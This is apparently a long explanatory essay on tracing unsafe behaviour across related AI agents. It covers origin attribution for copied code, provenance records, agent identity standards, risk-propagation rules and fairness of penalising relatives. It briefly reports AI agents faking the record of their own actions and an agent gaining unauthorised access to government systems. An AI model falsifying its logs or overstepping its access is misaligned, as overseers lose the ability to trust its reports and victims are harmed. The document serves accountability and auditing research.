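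*Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Yu and Cui, 2026) describes a way to trace such a fault when nobody has recorded the copying. It needs only the agents' old code and the time each version appeared.

### From C back to A

Suppose the four purchasing agents can now revise their own code and copy functions from a shared library. Each has a function for deciding what to do with an invoice.

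In March, A's version 3 starts paying invoices marked "urgent" without asking anyone. In April, B copies the function into its version 2. In May, B makes a harmless change in version 5 that sends invoices over $10,000 to a manager instead of a clerk. In June, C copies the changed function from B into its version 4 and then keeps revising it. D had arrived at the same rule for urgent invoices independently in February.

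In August an auditor notices that C's version 7 pays urgent invoices without approval. The auditor has all the old code but doesn't know who copied from whom. Yu and Cui's method would work as follows.

1. Run C's old versions on an urgent invoice to find the first unsafe one. This is version 4, so C's later revisions no longer matter.
2. Compare the text of C's function with the other agents' versions of it, and shortlist the three agents with the most similar code.
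3. Take up to two versions from each of them, the first unsafe one and the one whose function looks most like C's.
4. Put each candidate's function into C's version 4 in place of C's own, and run the result on a fixed set of invoices. The candidate passes only if every response stays the same, including the responses to ordinary invoices.
5. If several candidates pass, choose the earliest. Go back to that agent's first unsafe version and repeat the search from there, until no earlier candidate passes.

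Step 4 can be written as

$$\phi(\alpha[r \leftarrow v]) = \phi(\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is C's version 4, $r$ is the function under suspicion, $v$ is the candidate that replaces it, and $\phi$ is the program's full list of responses.

| Candidate function | Urgent invoices | Invoices over $10,000 | Same as C's version 4? | Same as B's version 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, version 3 | Pays | Asks a clerk | No | Yes |
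| B, version 2 | Pays | Asks a clerk | No | |
| B, version 5 | Pays | Asks a manager | Yes | |
| D, version 1 | Pays | Pays | No | No |

In the first round, only B's version 5 passes. B's first unsafe version was version 2, so the auditor searches again from there, and A's version 3 passes. In a third round, the auditor finds nothing earlier that matches A, so the fault began in A's version 3. If nothing had passed in the first round, the auditor would have concluded that the fault arose in C itself.

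Simpler methods fail on this history. Choosing the earliest unsafe code would identify D as the source, but no other agent copied D's code. An auditor who tested only each agent's first unsafe version would have missed B, and one who stopped after a single round would have taken B for the source.

### How well the method works

Yu and Cui tested the method on 158 queries in 85 controlled scenarios, each with three to seven agents. In 135 of these queries the fault had come from another agent, and in 23 it had arisen in the agent being audited. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the exact agent and version, or correctly reported that there was no outside source.

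| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look for the most similar program text | 20.9% |
| Look for the earliest unsafe version | 42.4% |
| Swap in every version from every other agent, but search only one round | 77.2% |
| Yu and Cui's full method | 96.8% |

Comparing ordinary behaviour separates inherited faults from independent ones. Yu and Cui tried a simplified version of the method that skipped this comparison and accepted any function that reproduced the unsafe act. It wrongly traced all 23 independent faults to an outside source. Adding the comparison corrected all 23 but lowered accuracy on inherited faults from 84.4% to 71.1%, because agents in the middle of a chain had often changed the function before passing it on. Testing two versions from each agent and searching in several rounds recovered most of those cases, but either step alone made almost no difference.

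Yu and Cui constructed all the histories themselves and planted one fault in each line of copying. Nearly all the histories used the same task, in which the fault let a certain kind of request skip confirmation. Yu and Cui also refined the method on these histories, which may have inflated the 96.8%. But on 34 queries from histories they generated afterwards, the method got every answer right, while the one-round search got 22 right.

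In a small test of another fault, the method did less well, finding the origin in three of five cases. The correct code required approval for risk scores of 0.8 or higher, while the faulty code required it only for scores above 0.8. In the two cases where the method failed, an agent in the middle of the chain had made a harmless change that happened to make its function behave like an unrelated agent's function with the same fault. Agents on the same model might produce such matches more often, since they tend to make similar choices, but Yu and Cui did not compare models.

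The small number of agents also made the task easier. Scenarios averaged five agents, so a shortlist of three usually included most of the possible sources. When Yu and Cui shortened the list to two, accuracy fell to 58.9%. A public library with thousands of contributors would need a much better way to choose candidates. All the agents also started from the same program, so one agent's function almost always fitted into another's code, which often wouldn't be the case for separately written agents.

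The most serious limit is that the auditor needs complete archives. Yu and Cui deleted the true source's archive in each of the 135 cases of inherited faults and ran the method again. It reported no outside source in seven cases and identified the wrong agent in the other 128. If A's owner deletes A's old code, the trail in the example ends at B, and the auditor cannot tell that an earlier link is missing.

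### What a record has to identify

The auditor's job would have been much easier if C's owner had noted in June that the function came from B's version 5, and B's owner had noted in April that it came from A's version 3. Such notes would also have survived the loss of A's archive.

A useful record has to identify at least four things separately: the model family, the deployed version, the wrapper (the code and tools around the model) and the deployer. In *ARMS*, Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues (2025) propose a system for judging how far open-source projects should trust the people and agents that contribute code. They argue that such a system makes no sense for agents until it can distinguish at least these four.

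| Entity | For purchasing agent A | What an investigator can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | The base model it shares with C | Warn C's owner |
| Deployed version | The release in use when A paid the fraudster | Tell whether a later release still has the fault |
| Wrapper | The purchasing code it shares with B | Tell a missing check in the code from a gullible model |
| Deployer | The manufacturer, which also runs D | Find the other agents that read the same supplier list |

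If a record merges these entities, the wrong party can get the blame. Kalu and colleagues give the example of a trustworthy deployer who uses someone else's risky wrapper. A record that gives only an agent's brand name has a similar problem. The agent may have had ten versions in a year, so a failure in March is weak evidence about the version on sale in December.

Even identifying these four entities doesn't distinguish one running copy from another. If the manufacturer runs a thousand copies of A, perhaps only one of them read the forged email and saved the false account number. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that engineers who write internet standards are discussing this problem, because existing standards have not always separated a program's identity from that of a particular running copy. Subagents make the problem harder,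 since they may exist for only a few minutes.

### Component lists, build records and logs

A component list, or software bill of materials, names every package in a program and its version. After the attack on TanStack, a deployer with up-to-date lists could have searched them for the 84 malicious versions and known within minutes which agents to isolate. An agent's list should also include its model, system prompt, skill files and connected tools, since any of these can carry a fault. But the list normally leaves out functions pasted in from another project, so investigators would still need a method like Yu and Cui's.

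A signed build record identifies the source code that went into a program, the system that built it and when it was built. It is one kind of attestation, a signed statement about an agent's model, code or deployer that others can check. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the statement is true or that the program is safe, which is why the malicious TanStack packages passed provenance checks. Even so, investigators can use a build record to decide which system to examine first.

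A deployer who rents a model can record only what the provider discloses. If the provider secretly substitutes a cheaper model, the deployer's record will be wrong even though the deployer was honest. Statistical tests of a model's identity are therefore useful for checking the record.

Logs show what an agent did after it went into service, but they are much less useful if several agents log in as the same user. If A and D both use the manufacturer's password for the accounts system, the system's log shows that the manufacturer paid the fraudster, but not which agent made the payment. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends giving each agent its own identity and attaching the identity of the person it is working for, so that the log shows both.

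An agent should also be unable to edit its own log. Some of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face worked out how to fake the record of their actions, so their own accounts could have misled an investigator who had no other evidence.

### Agents that identify themselves

Within one company, separate logins do much to show which agent did what. Between companies, agents have no widely adopted way to prove who they are. Amazon recently blocked Meta's shopping agent Muse, partly because Muse did not identify itself as an agent. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a short piece of text in each request. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals* compares this to asking visitors to state their name at an unguarded door, since any program can send the text.

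NIST, the US standards agency, is working on better ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. It outlined the project in February in a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which drew more than 600 responses. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and three co-authors, 2026) set out ten principles based partly on those responses. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet the principles, and it has yet to publish its practical guide. Its work isn't binding, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's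 frameworks often influence what regulators expect and what buyers demand.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is also considering the problem. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) at companies including Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI, proposes using existing standards. According to API Evangelist's summary, each agent gets one identifier and short-lived credentials, which it receives only after presenting evidence about itself. An IETF working group has adopted the proposal and is developing it under a new name, but it is still a draft.

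Identifying an agent at one service doesn't show what happened when that agent passed work to another one elsewhere. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), another draft, describes records that would let an auditor reconstruct the chain from a user's request to the final action, including every agent that delegated part of the job. Progress has been slow. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a meeting on the subject in May, which the IETF turned down in July. According to Flanagan, the meeting took place later in the year.

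### What the law requires, and whom reports reach

The EU AI Act requires some useful records, though not for the purpose of tracing faults between agents. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document how it trained and tested the model, show this documentation to regulators on request, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may have to document only its own changes, so an investigator could need records from several companies to reconstruct how one model was developed. Most openly published models are exempt from these requirements unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Since developers often build on open models, records of the original model may be missing.

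For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act will also require technical documentation and automatic logs, which companies must keep for at least six months. That would barely cover the invoice function example, where the fault appeared in March and the auditor noticed it in August. An agent that pays a manufacturer's suppliers probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway.

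One company's records help others only if it shares what it finds. C's owner could do little with a report that "a purchasing agent paid a fraudster", but could test C the same day if the report also gave the base model, its version and the wording of the email.

Reports can also arrive months late. McMullen, who heads the technology company AmanTrue, writes in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test* that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June to systems behind a statistics portal of Services Australia, a government agency. The agency found out in September, when OpenAI told it. McMullen concludes that governments should keep their own records and not depend on the company whose agent caused the incident. Relatedly, Parnes (2026) complains in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guidance leaves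 victims exposed.

### Linking agents to a deployer

When an agent doesn't identify its deployer, an investigator can look for things it shares with other agents, such as a payment account, a signing key or a network address. Neighbouring network addresses are weak evidence, because thousands of unrelated customers of one cloud company may use them. A shared signing key is much better evidence, because in principle only its owner can use it. Even an exact match in model and wrapper is weak evidence of a shared deployer, since anyone can rent a popular model and download a popular framework.

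A deployer can give its agent a signed token to present with each request, which should show which running agent received permission and from whom. The identity company Indicio also wants to tie each agent to a credential that a government or bank has issued to the person behind it. In its example, reported in Biometric Update's *Indicio*, a household assistant spends 120,000 of a traveller's air miles without permission. The airline can see that someone used the correct login, but not whether the request came from her, her husband or a thief.

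All these links can fail. In 2018, attackers stole the credentials of a maintainer of ESLint, a popular tool that checks JavaScript code, and published malicious updates under the maintainer's name. An investigator who relied on the account would have wrongly blamed the maintainer. Kalu and colleagues exclude such impersonation from the scope of their system because the system needs stable identities to work.

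Records can also trace a fault to the right account without showing who controls it. The person who planted a backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils opened an account in January 2021, contributed useful work and eventually became a co-maintainer. The backdoor came to light in March 2024. The project's records correctly linked it to that account but didn't identify the person behind it.

A deployer with a bad history can open a new account. Kalu and colleagues warn that a malicious or low-quality agent may keep reappearing under slightly different names. If accounts are free, tracing a fault to an old one does little to deter its owner. A registry could ask for a deposit or proof of a registered business. This would make each new account more expensive, but it would also burden an honest student who wants to publish a first agent. Statistical tests may show that the new agent uses the same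 model as the old one, but many agents from innocent deployers will match too.

Missing records are harder to interpret than false ones. A deployer may have lost them, never made them or deleted them to avoid a penalty. Kalu and colleagues recommend treating missing information as unknown rather than as evidence against the contributor. This policy is fair to newcomers, but if leaving a record out has no consequences, a deployer with something to hide will leave it out. A project can reduce this problem by requiring more checks of any code whose history is unknown, without treating the contributor as guilty.

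Whether anyone can require records depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents under one organisation, agents from several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. The manufacturer can require full records for A and D. An online marketplace can refuse entry to agents without such records. On the open internet, a company can turn away an unidentified agent, as Amazon did, but it can't make the agent's deployer keep records.

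### What disclosure costs

The more reliably a record links agents to a person, the more it reveals about that person. In Flanagan's example, a traveller asks an agent to find a cheap flight to a job interview, and tells it about a medical condition the flight must suit and a current employer who must not find out. Browsing a few airline websites would reveal far less. Services that receive the same identifier can combine their data about the traveller. A central register avoids some of this sharing, but Indicio points out that its operator would see every booking.

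An agent could instead show a different identifier to each service, while the issuer keeps a private list of which identifiers belong to the same agent. Two airlines couldn't use the identifiers to match their records of the agent, but after a failure, an investigator with a good reason could ask the issuer to reveal the link. This makes tracing slower and requires everyone to trust the issuer.

Many transactions don't require a name. Flanagan notes that a service can check whether an agent has permission to do something without learning who granted it. Kalu and colleagues suggest going further with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement is true without revealing the evidence for it. A contributor could prove they had met a project's security requirements without handing over years of activity logs. The researchers also want contributors to choose whether to share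 such data and to see exactly what a project would receive. These measures protect privacy well in routine dealings but help less after an accident, when an investigator needs the details the proof was designed to hide.

Companies have reasons to keep full component lists private. A list can show competitors which base model a product uses and which suppliers the company depends on, and it can show attackers which packages are out of date. The EU's approach of giving regulators detailed documentation and everyone else less limits this exposure, but it also means the owner of a related agent may never see the entry they need to trace a fault.

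A company could also publish only a hash of its records, a short code calculated from the file that would change if anyone altered it. C's owner might publish the hash of a document that names C's base model and the source of each copied function, with a long random number added so that nobody can guess the contents. If C later pays a fraudster, an investigator can demand the document and check it against the hash. A match would prove that C's owner had not changed the document after the failure, though the owner could still have lied in the original.

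## How much should one agent's failure count against its relatives?

Records and lineage tests may show that C runs on A's base model. C's owner then has to decide how likely C is to have the same fault as A, usually before anyone knows what that fault is. The owner can calculate this probability from rough estimates for the possible causes.

### The odds for B, C and D

Suppose that on the first morning an investigator puts the chance that A's fault lies in the base model at 20%, in the purchasing code at 30%, in the manufacturer's settings at 20%, and in something unique to A at 30%. Suppose also that any agent has a 1% chance of a similar fault for unrelated reasons. These numbers are all invented.

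C shares only the model with A. If the model is at fault, C has the fault too, and otherwise C has only the background chance:

$$P(\text{C faulty}) = 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.208$$

The same calculation gives 20.8% for D, which shares the settings, and 30.7% for B, which shares the code. C is about 21 times as likely to be faulty as an unrelated agent, but it is probably still sound.

C's owner now tries the shared model on ten forged emails, and it handles all of them correctly. If each email had a 30% chance of exposing a real model fault, a faulty model would pass all ten with probability $0.7^{10}$, or about 2.8%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is at fault falls from 20% to

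$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7^{10}}{0.2 \times 0.7^{10} + 0.8} \approx 0.007$$

That is about 0.7%, and C's own chance of a fault falls to 1.7%. But something made A pay, so the other explanations become more likely, and B and D look riskier than before.

If instead nobody runs the tests and C pays a fraudster the same way A did, the model is almost certainly the cause (96%), which nearly clears B and D.

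| Agent | After A's failure | After ten clean tests of the model | If C fails too |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (same code) | 30.7% | 37.9% | 2.4% |
| C (same model) | 20.8% | 1.7% | Failed |
| D (same deployer) | 20.8% | 25.6% | 2.0% |
| Unrelated agent | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A second failure among A's relatives can therefore make the rest less suspect. This assumes that A's failure had a single cause, but A may have failed only because it had both an easily fooled model and carelessly written code.

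The calculation also assumes that the ten tests are independent, meaning that passing one email doesn't change a faulty model's chance of passing the next. Ten near-copies of one email would amount to a single test and leave a 15% chance that the model is at fault. Or suppose half the possible model faults appear only in long conversations, so no single email can expose them, while each email has a 60% chance of exposing a fault of the other kind. The average is still 30% per test, but after ten clean results the chance of a model fault is 11%, and another hundred clean results would hardly change it. The owner would learn more from testing a few long conversations.

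Good tests also make the invented starting numbers matter less. If the investigator had put the chance of a model fault at 5%, the estimate for C would have started at 6%. With a 50% chance, it would have started at just over 50%. After ten clean, independent tests, those two estimates would fall to 1.1% and 3.7%.

### When to suspend a relative

Let $p$ be the probability that an agent is faulty, $H$ the harm to expect from a faulty agent over the period of a suspension, and $c$ the cost of suspending the agent for that period. Leaving it running has an expected cost of $pH$. Suspending it costs $c$ whether or not it is faulty. The owner should therefore suspend it if

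$$pH > c \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{H}$$

Suppose a faulty purchasing agent has a 10% chance each day of receiving a forged invoice for $60,000, so the expected harm is $6,000 a day. Suspending an agent costs $1,500 a day in late deliveries, so suspension is worthwhile when the probability that the agent is faulty exceeds 25%. B's owner should therefore suspend it at 30.7%, while C and D should keep working at 20.8%. After the clean tests of the model, D rises to 25.6%, just above the threshold, even though it doesn't use that model. The inputs are guesses, so that margin is too small to rely on, but the tests are right to increase suspicion of D.

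Cheaper precautions make sense at much lower probabilities. If having a person approve every new bank account costs $300 a day and stops all the fraud, the threshold falls to 5%. B, C and D should all get this check on the first morning. C can lose it after the tests, and unrelated agents, at 1%, never need it. Kalu and colleagues recommend something similar for contributors with low scores. A project would have two people review their code, or limit them to less critical code, rather than reject them.

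A suspension should end when new evidence lowers $p$ below the threshold, so whoever orders one should also order the tests that could provide that evidence. The harm $H$ can change too. A fraudster who has just succeeded with A may send the same email to other firms that week, which is a reason to act quickly and review the decision soon afterwards.

The rule works less well for large groups of relatives. Fifty copies of C would probably all be faulty or all be sound, so an owner who couldn't survive fifty simultaneous losses should act at a lower probability of a fault than the rule suggests (the models of shared shocks cover such losses). Suspending all fifty may also cost more than fifty times as much as suspending one, because no agent is left to take over the work. The rule is based only on costs and doesn't settle whether it is fair to make a sound agent's owner bear them.

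### Rules that pass risk along

Few organisations could do this calculation for every pair of agents they run. Researchers have proposed simpler rules that automatically change the scores of connected agents when one agent fails.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes that a bank keep a map of its agents, with an arrow from each agent to any other that uses its output. Each agent has a risk score based on how much damage it could do, how little supervision it has and which tools it can use. An agent gains 15 points for every upstream agent that has failed a test, and 5 for every upstream agent that the bank has blocked. Reviewers use these points only to see how badly a failure has affected an agent. Under a separate rule, the bank blocks any agent with a failed or blocked agent anywhere upstream, even if it passes its own tests.

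Song and colleagues use a gentler rule in SkillOps, their system for maintaining libraries of agent skills. It scores skills rather than agents, but the same formula could apply to either:

$$R_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{own}} + \alpha \max(R_{\text{upstream}})$$

$R_{\text{own}}$ is the risk visible in the skill itself, such as a high failure rate. The second term uses only the riskiest of the skills that feed into this one, on the reasoning that one bad input is enough to spoil the result. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much upstream risk counts. Song and colleagues don't say what value it should have.

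Suppose A sends its orders to a planning agent, which sends a schedule to a reporting agent. A's own risk is 0.9, the other two have 0.1 each, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The formula doesn't cover agents with nothing upstream, so we keep A's score at 0.9. In the first round, the planning agent's score becomes 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. In the second, the reporting agent's score becomes 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the scores don't change after that.

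Computer security has a longer history of scoring by association. *Polonium* (Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues, 2011) describes how the security company Symantec estimated the reputation of files on a network with a billion nodes. The system scored a file by the hygiene of the machines it appeared on, according to *Large Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*. A later Symantec system, Aesop, linked files directly to similar files. Of the files that Symantec had otherwise taken more than a week to label, Aesop identified 79% of the malicious ones and 99% of the benign ones, according to *Guilt by Association*. *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) cites similar work on web domains and network addresses.

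Both Symantec systems use belief propagation, in which each node repeatedly sends its neighbours a message about how likely they are to be bad. In the standard form, node $i$'s message to node $j$ is

$$m_{ij}(x_j) \propto \sum_{x_i} \phi_i(x_i)\,\psi(x_i,x_j) \prod_{k \neq j} m_{ki}(x_i)$$

Here $x$ is a node's state (good or bad), $\phi_i$ is the starting belief about node $i$, and $\psi$ expresses how strongly the states of linked nodes tend to match. The product covers the messages from all of $i$'s neighbours except $j$, so that $j$'s own message isn't sent straight back to it.

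Suppose that in the three-agent chain, linked agents are in the same state 80% of the time, A is certainly bad, and the other two each start with a 50% chance of being bad. The planning agent's chance then rises to 80%, and the reporting agent's rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

| Rule | A | Planning agent | Reporting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Failed | +15 points, blocked | +20 points, blocked |
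| Song and colleagues, $\alpha$ = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Belief propagation, 80% alike | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The last two rules reduce suspicion with distance from the failed agent, while the bank's rule blocks an agent ten steps away just as it blocks one a single step away. The bank's rule might be right if every agent passes on whatever it receives, but it is much too strict if the planning agent checks its orders against last month's.

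There is little evidence that any of these rules works for agents. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 agents, made one fail, and inserted abnormal reasoning into that agent and the six downstream of it. The rule blocked those six, and a separate monitor then found abnormal reasoning in all seven. Because the researchers had put it there, the simulation can't show whether blocking the six was justified. Song and colleagues report that passing risk between skills raised success on household tasks by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, which is one extra task out of 185. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that this part of the system doesn't currently improve success.

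### Kinship is not dependence

An agent that uses another's output depends on that agent and can receive bad output from it directly. Two agents that run on the same model may never exchange anything. The bank's rule counts failures only through dependence, so A's failure would add nothing to the scores of B and C, even though B has a 30.7% chance of being faulty.

Adding arrows for shared models or code would make matters worse. An arrow from A to C would block C as soon as A failed. Because the rule ignores an agent's own results, C would stay blocked however many tests it passed, even though ten clean tests would reduce its chance of a fault to 1.7%. C would also stay blocked until A passed, even if an investigation had already traced A's failure to the manufacturer's settings.

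Belief propagation can use either kind of link, but *DeviceWatch* (2019), which looks for compromised phones, points out that its effectiveness depends on how strongly the linked nodes are associated. Malware and the server that controls it are closely associated. A popular base model may connect thousands of agents with nothing else in common, so a link through it should count for far less than a link through twenty lines of copied payment code.

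Linked agents aren't always alike. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (2017) notes that belief propagation can also work on networks where linked nodes tend to differ. A rule that assumes linked agents are alike will mark an agent that inspects suspicious payments as faulty, because it has many links to faulty agents. The same rule makes a bad agent look better if it does a lot of harmless business with reputable ones.

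Song and colleagues' formula has a related weakness, because low-risk suppliers can greatly lower a high-risk agent's score even though the agent itself is no safer. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, an agent whose own risk is 0.9 scores only 0.5 if everything upstream of it has a risk of 0.1.

### One cause, counted several times

In the bank simulation, an agent that formats reports gains 25 points: 15 because a trading agent upstream has failed, and 5 for each of two blocked agents in between. The bank blocked those two only because the trading agent had failed, so the rule counts one failure three times. Narayanan and Nagaraj treat the total as a measure of how deeply an agent is embedded in the cascade, and don't use it to decide what to block. A reviewer would be wrong to read it as the likelihood that the agent is faulty.

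Belief propagation can make a much larger error of this kind. Suppose C has links to five agents that have all failed, and each link alone would put the odds that C is faulty at 4 to 1. The method multiplies the five odds, which gives 1,024 to 1, or a 99.9% probability. If all five failed because they read the same corrupted supplier list, they amount to at most one piece of evidence, and the odds should be no higher than 4 to 1.

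Taking the worst upstream score avoids this kind of addition, but it can underestimate the risk. If an agent relies on two others, each with a 50% chance of being faulty for separate reasons, the chance that at least one is faulty is 75%. The maximum is still 50%, which would be correct if both had the same fault or neither did. Choosing between these answers requires information about why the upstream agents might fail.

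An agent's score can also feed back into itself. Suppose two agents read each other's work, and their own risks are 0.9 and 0.1. Under Song and colleagues' formula, with $\alpha$ at 0.5, the scores settle at about 0.63 and 0.37. They always settle, because the amount fed back shrinks with each trip round the loop, but about a quarter of the first agent's 0.63 is its own score returning. Narayanan and Nagaraj instead replace a loop with a separate copy of each agent for every round. If the map marks all three copies of a failed agent as failed, an agent downstream could gain 45 points from one failure.

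A worse feedback loop can form when agents use scores to choose whom to work with, and Kalu and colleagues warn that a reputation system for agents must account for this. An agent with a slightly higher score gets more work and collects more good reports, which raises its score further. An agent that lost points because a relative failed gets no work, so it cannot show that it is sound.

### Fifty witnesses on one model

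Reports from other agents might seem a good way to settle such cases. If fifty agents say that C handled their invoices properly, C's owner would like to count that as fifty pieces of evidence. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, explains why it may be worth little more than one. (In computer security, a Sybil attack is one participant posing as many.)

For agents whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, $m$ reports contain as much information as

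$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + \rho(m-1)}$$

independent ones. The formula is exact only for a simple model in which all reports are equally accurate, every pair is equally correlated, and errors follow a normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.5, fifty reports are worth about two, and no number of reports is worth more than two.

Bara tested the idea with a small language model that estimated the revenue of fictional companies from memos containing errors. Each set of estimates produced a range that should have included the true revenue 95% of the time. With one estimate from one memo, the range did so 94% of the time. Treating 32 estimates from the same memo as independent made the range far too narrow, and it included the true revenue only 26% of the time. Treating 16 estimates as independent worked well when each came from a different memo, and the range included the true revenue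 93% of the time.

The repeated estimates shared the memo's errors, and the model also tended to misread a given memo the same way each time. Its reading errors had a correlation of about 0.72. When Bara's values are put into the formula, 32 estimates from one memo are worth about 1.2 independent ones. A method that allowed for both kinds of shared error brought the figure back to about 95%, though Bara chose to test it only after a simpler correction had proved inadequate. These results come from one small model and one type of document, so the exact numbers won't carry over to purchasing agents.

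Complaints from related agents should be discounted as much as their praise. If forty purchasing agents running on the same model all report a supplier as fraudulent after reading the same ambiguous notice, their reports may all come from one misreading.

Agents' reports alone don't reliably show whether the agents judged independently. Suppose two agents, each right 70% of the time, both say that C is sound, and we had no reason to lean either way beforehand. If they judged independently, C is sound with probability 84.5%. If the second copied the first, the probability is 70%. The reports are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only the reports can give the right probability in both.

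Comparing the wording of reports doesn't solve this either. Bara grouped reports by how similar their explanations were and treated each group as a separate source. Rewording the explanations changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while raising the true number of sources from one to four changed it by only 0.04. The rewording was deliberately artificial, but agents can rephrase one another's reports with almost no effort.

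Agents should therefore pass on the evidence behind a score along with the score. A report on C might include the reporting agent's model version, the invoices it saw, and whether it had already read another agent's verdict. Someone who receives fifty such reports can then see that they describe the same three invoices. Even a full record can omit a shared cause that nobody knew about, so reports that list separate sources may still be less independent than they look.

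For the same reason, Kalu and colleagues' advice to keep model, version, surrounding code and deployer separate is useful for scoring as well as tracing. A's failure would be recorded once, as a possible fault in each of the parts it used. If tests then found no fault in the model, every agent that runs on it, including C, would come under less suspicion. B and D would remain under suspicion for the parts nobody had yet checked.

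## Is it fair to penalise agents for what a related agent did?

When C's score is lowered because A paid a fraudster, C's owner loses money, even if C turns out to be sound. C's owner didn't write A's code, train the shared model or receive the forged email. A 20.8% chance that C is faulty may be a good reason to check its payments for a few days. That probability doesn't determine who should pay for the checks, or whether C should still be losing customers a year later.

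### Precaution and punishment

A precaution restricts an agent while it may have a fault, and ends when someone rules the fault out. A punishment is a lasting loss of reputation, access or money, imposed because of what somebody did. Health officials can reasonably quarantine a traveller who may have caught a disease, but fining them for that would make no sense.

A precaution can become a punishment without anyone deciding it should. Suppose an online marketplace suspends C on Monday, tests clear it on Thursday, and the marketplace leaves it off the approved list until December. After Thursday, the delay penalises C's owner for A's mistake. Public scores make this worse, because a customer who saw C's low score on Tuesday may never check it again.

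A week's suspension costs C's owner $10,500, at $1,500 a day, and delays payment to suppliers. The maker of the shared model loses only a few dollars in fees, even though its model is the reason for the suspicion. These parties can also be blameless in different senses.

| Who | What a penalty takes from them | What "blameless" could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Agent C | Permissions, its score | It does not have the fault |
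| C's owner | Income, customers | Chose and tested C with reasonable care, and acted on warnings |
| C's users and suppliers | Time, late payments | Had no say in how C works |
| The model's maker | Sales, the cost of repairs | Could not reasonably have found the fault, or warned customers as soon as it did |

C may share A's fault even if its owner was careful, or be free of it even if its owner never tested C. Precautions should therefore depend on the first row of the table, while punishment should depend on what the people in the other rows did.

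### Offenders who return under a new name

Penalties for individual offenders don't work well if an offender can easily return under a new identity. Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), using a game in which players meet at random and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheats get nothing. In every round some players leave and newcomers replace them.

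If players can change names freely, one can cheat, take a new name and return in the next round as an apparent newcomer. Players then gain by cheating if everyone treats newcomers well. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to accept it. Through these "dues", a player who takes a new name loses as much as they could gain by cheating. Newcomers who have done nothing wrong bear the same loss.

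The overall loss is modest. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average payoff is about 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable set of strategies does significantly better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes.

This is a good argument for being cautious with unknown agents, but a poor one for penalising relatives. If C has three years of public records under one name, it can't be A renamed, whichever model it runs on. The argument does apply to D. If the manufacturer can retire A and give its work to D, a bad record tied only to A does the manufacturer almost no harm, so the record should be tied to the deployer.

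Easily created identities are already a practical problem. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents and their reputations on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), most identities in its registries are placeholders without a working agent, and people use fake identities to manipulate reputations on all three blockchains in the study.

Friedman and Resnick also consider charging for each new name, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may shut out poorer honest players. They prefer an intermediary that gives each person only one name per market. A cryptographic technique lets the intermediary sign the name without seeing it, much as signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper also signs the page inside. A cheat can't get a second trusted name, and nobody has to reveal who they are. This would be harder to apply to companies,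 since one person can own several.

A deposit is another way to deter an offender without involving relatives. In a model by Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, a good reputation brings an agent more business, which gives it more to lose but also more to steal. Let $v$ be the money it handles in a period, $\theta$ the share it could steal, $f$ its fee as a share of $v$, and $R$ the cost of starting again after a theft. Looking only at the current period, and ignoring the cost of good service, theft doesn't pay if the deposit, as a share of $v$, is at least

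$$\frac{\theta - f - R/v}{1-a}$$

where $a$ is the cost of tying up each dollar of the deposit. Suppose an agent handles $100,000 a month, could steal 60% of it, earns a 5% fee and would need $5,000 to start again. A large company that loses 0.5% a month on tied-up money would need to deposit about $50,300, which costs it $251 a month, or 5% of its fee. A small company that loses 4% a month would need about $52,100, at a cost of $2,083, or 42% of its fee. The deposits could be smaller in practice, because the prospect of future business also discourages theft.

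### Members who police one another

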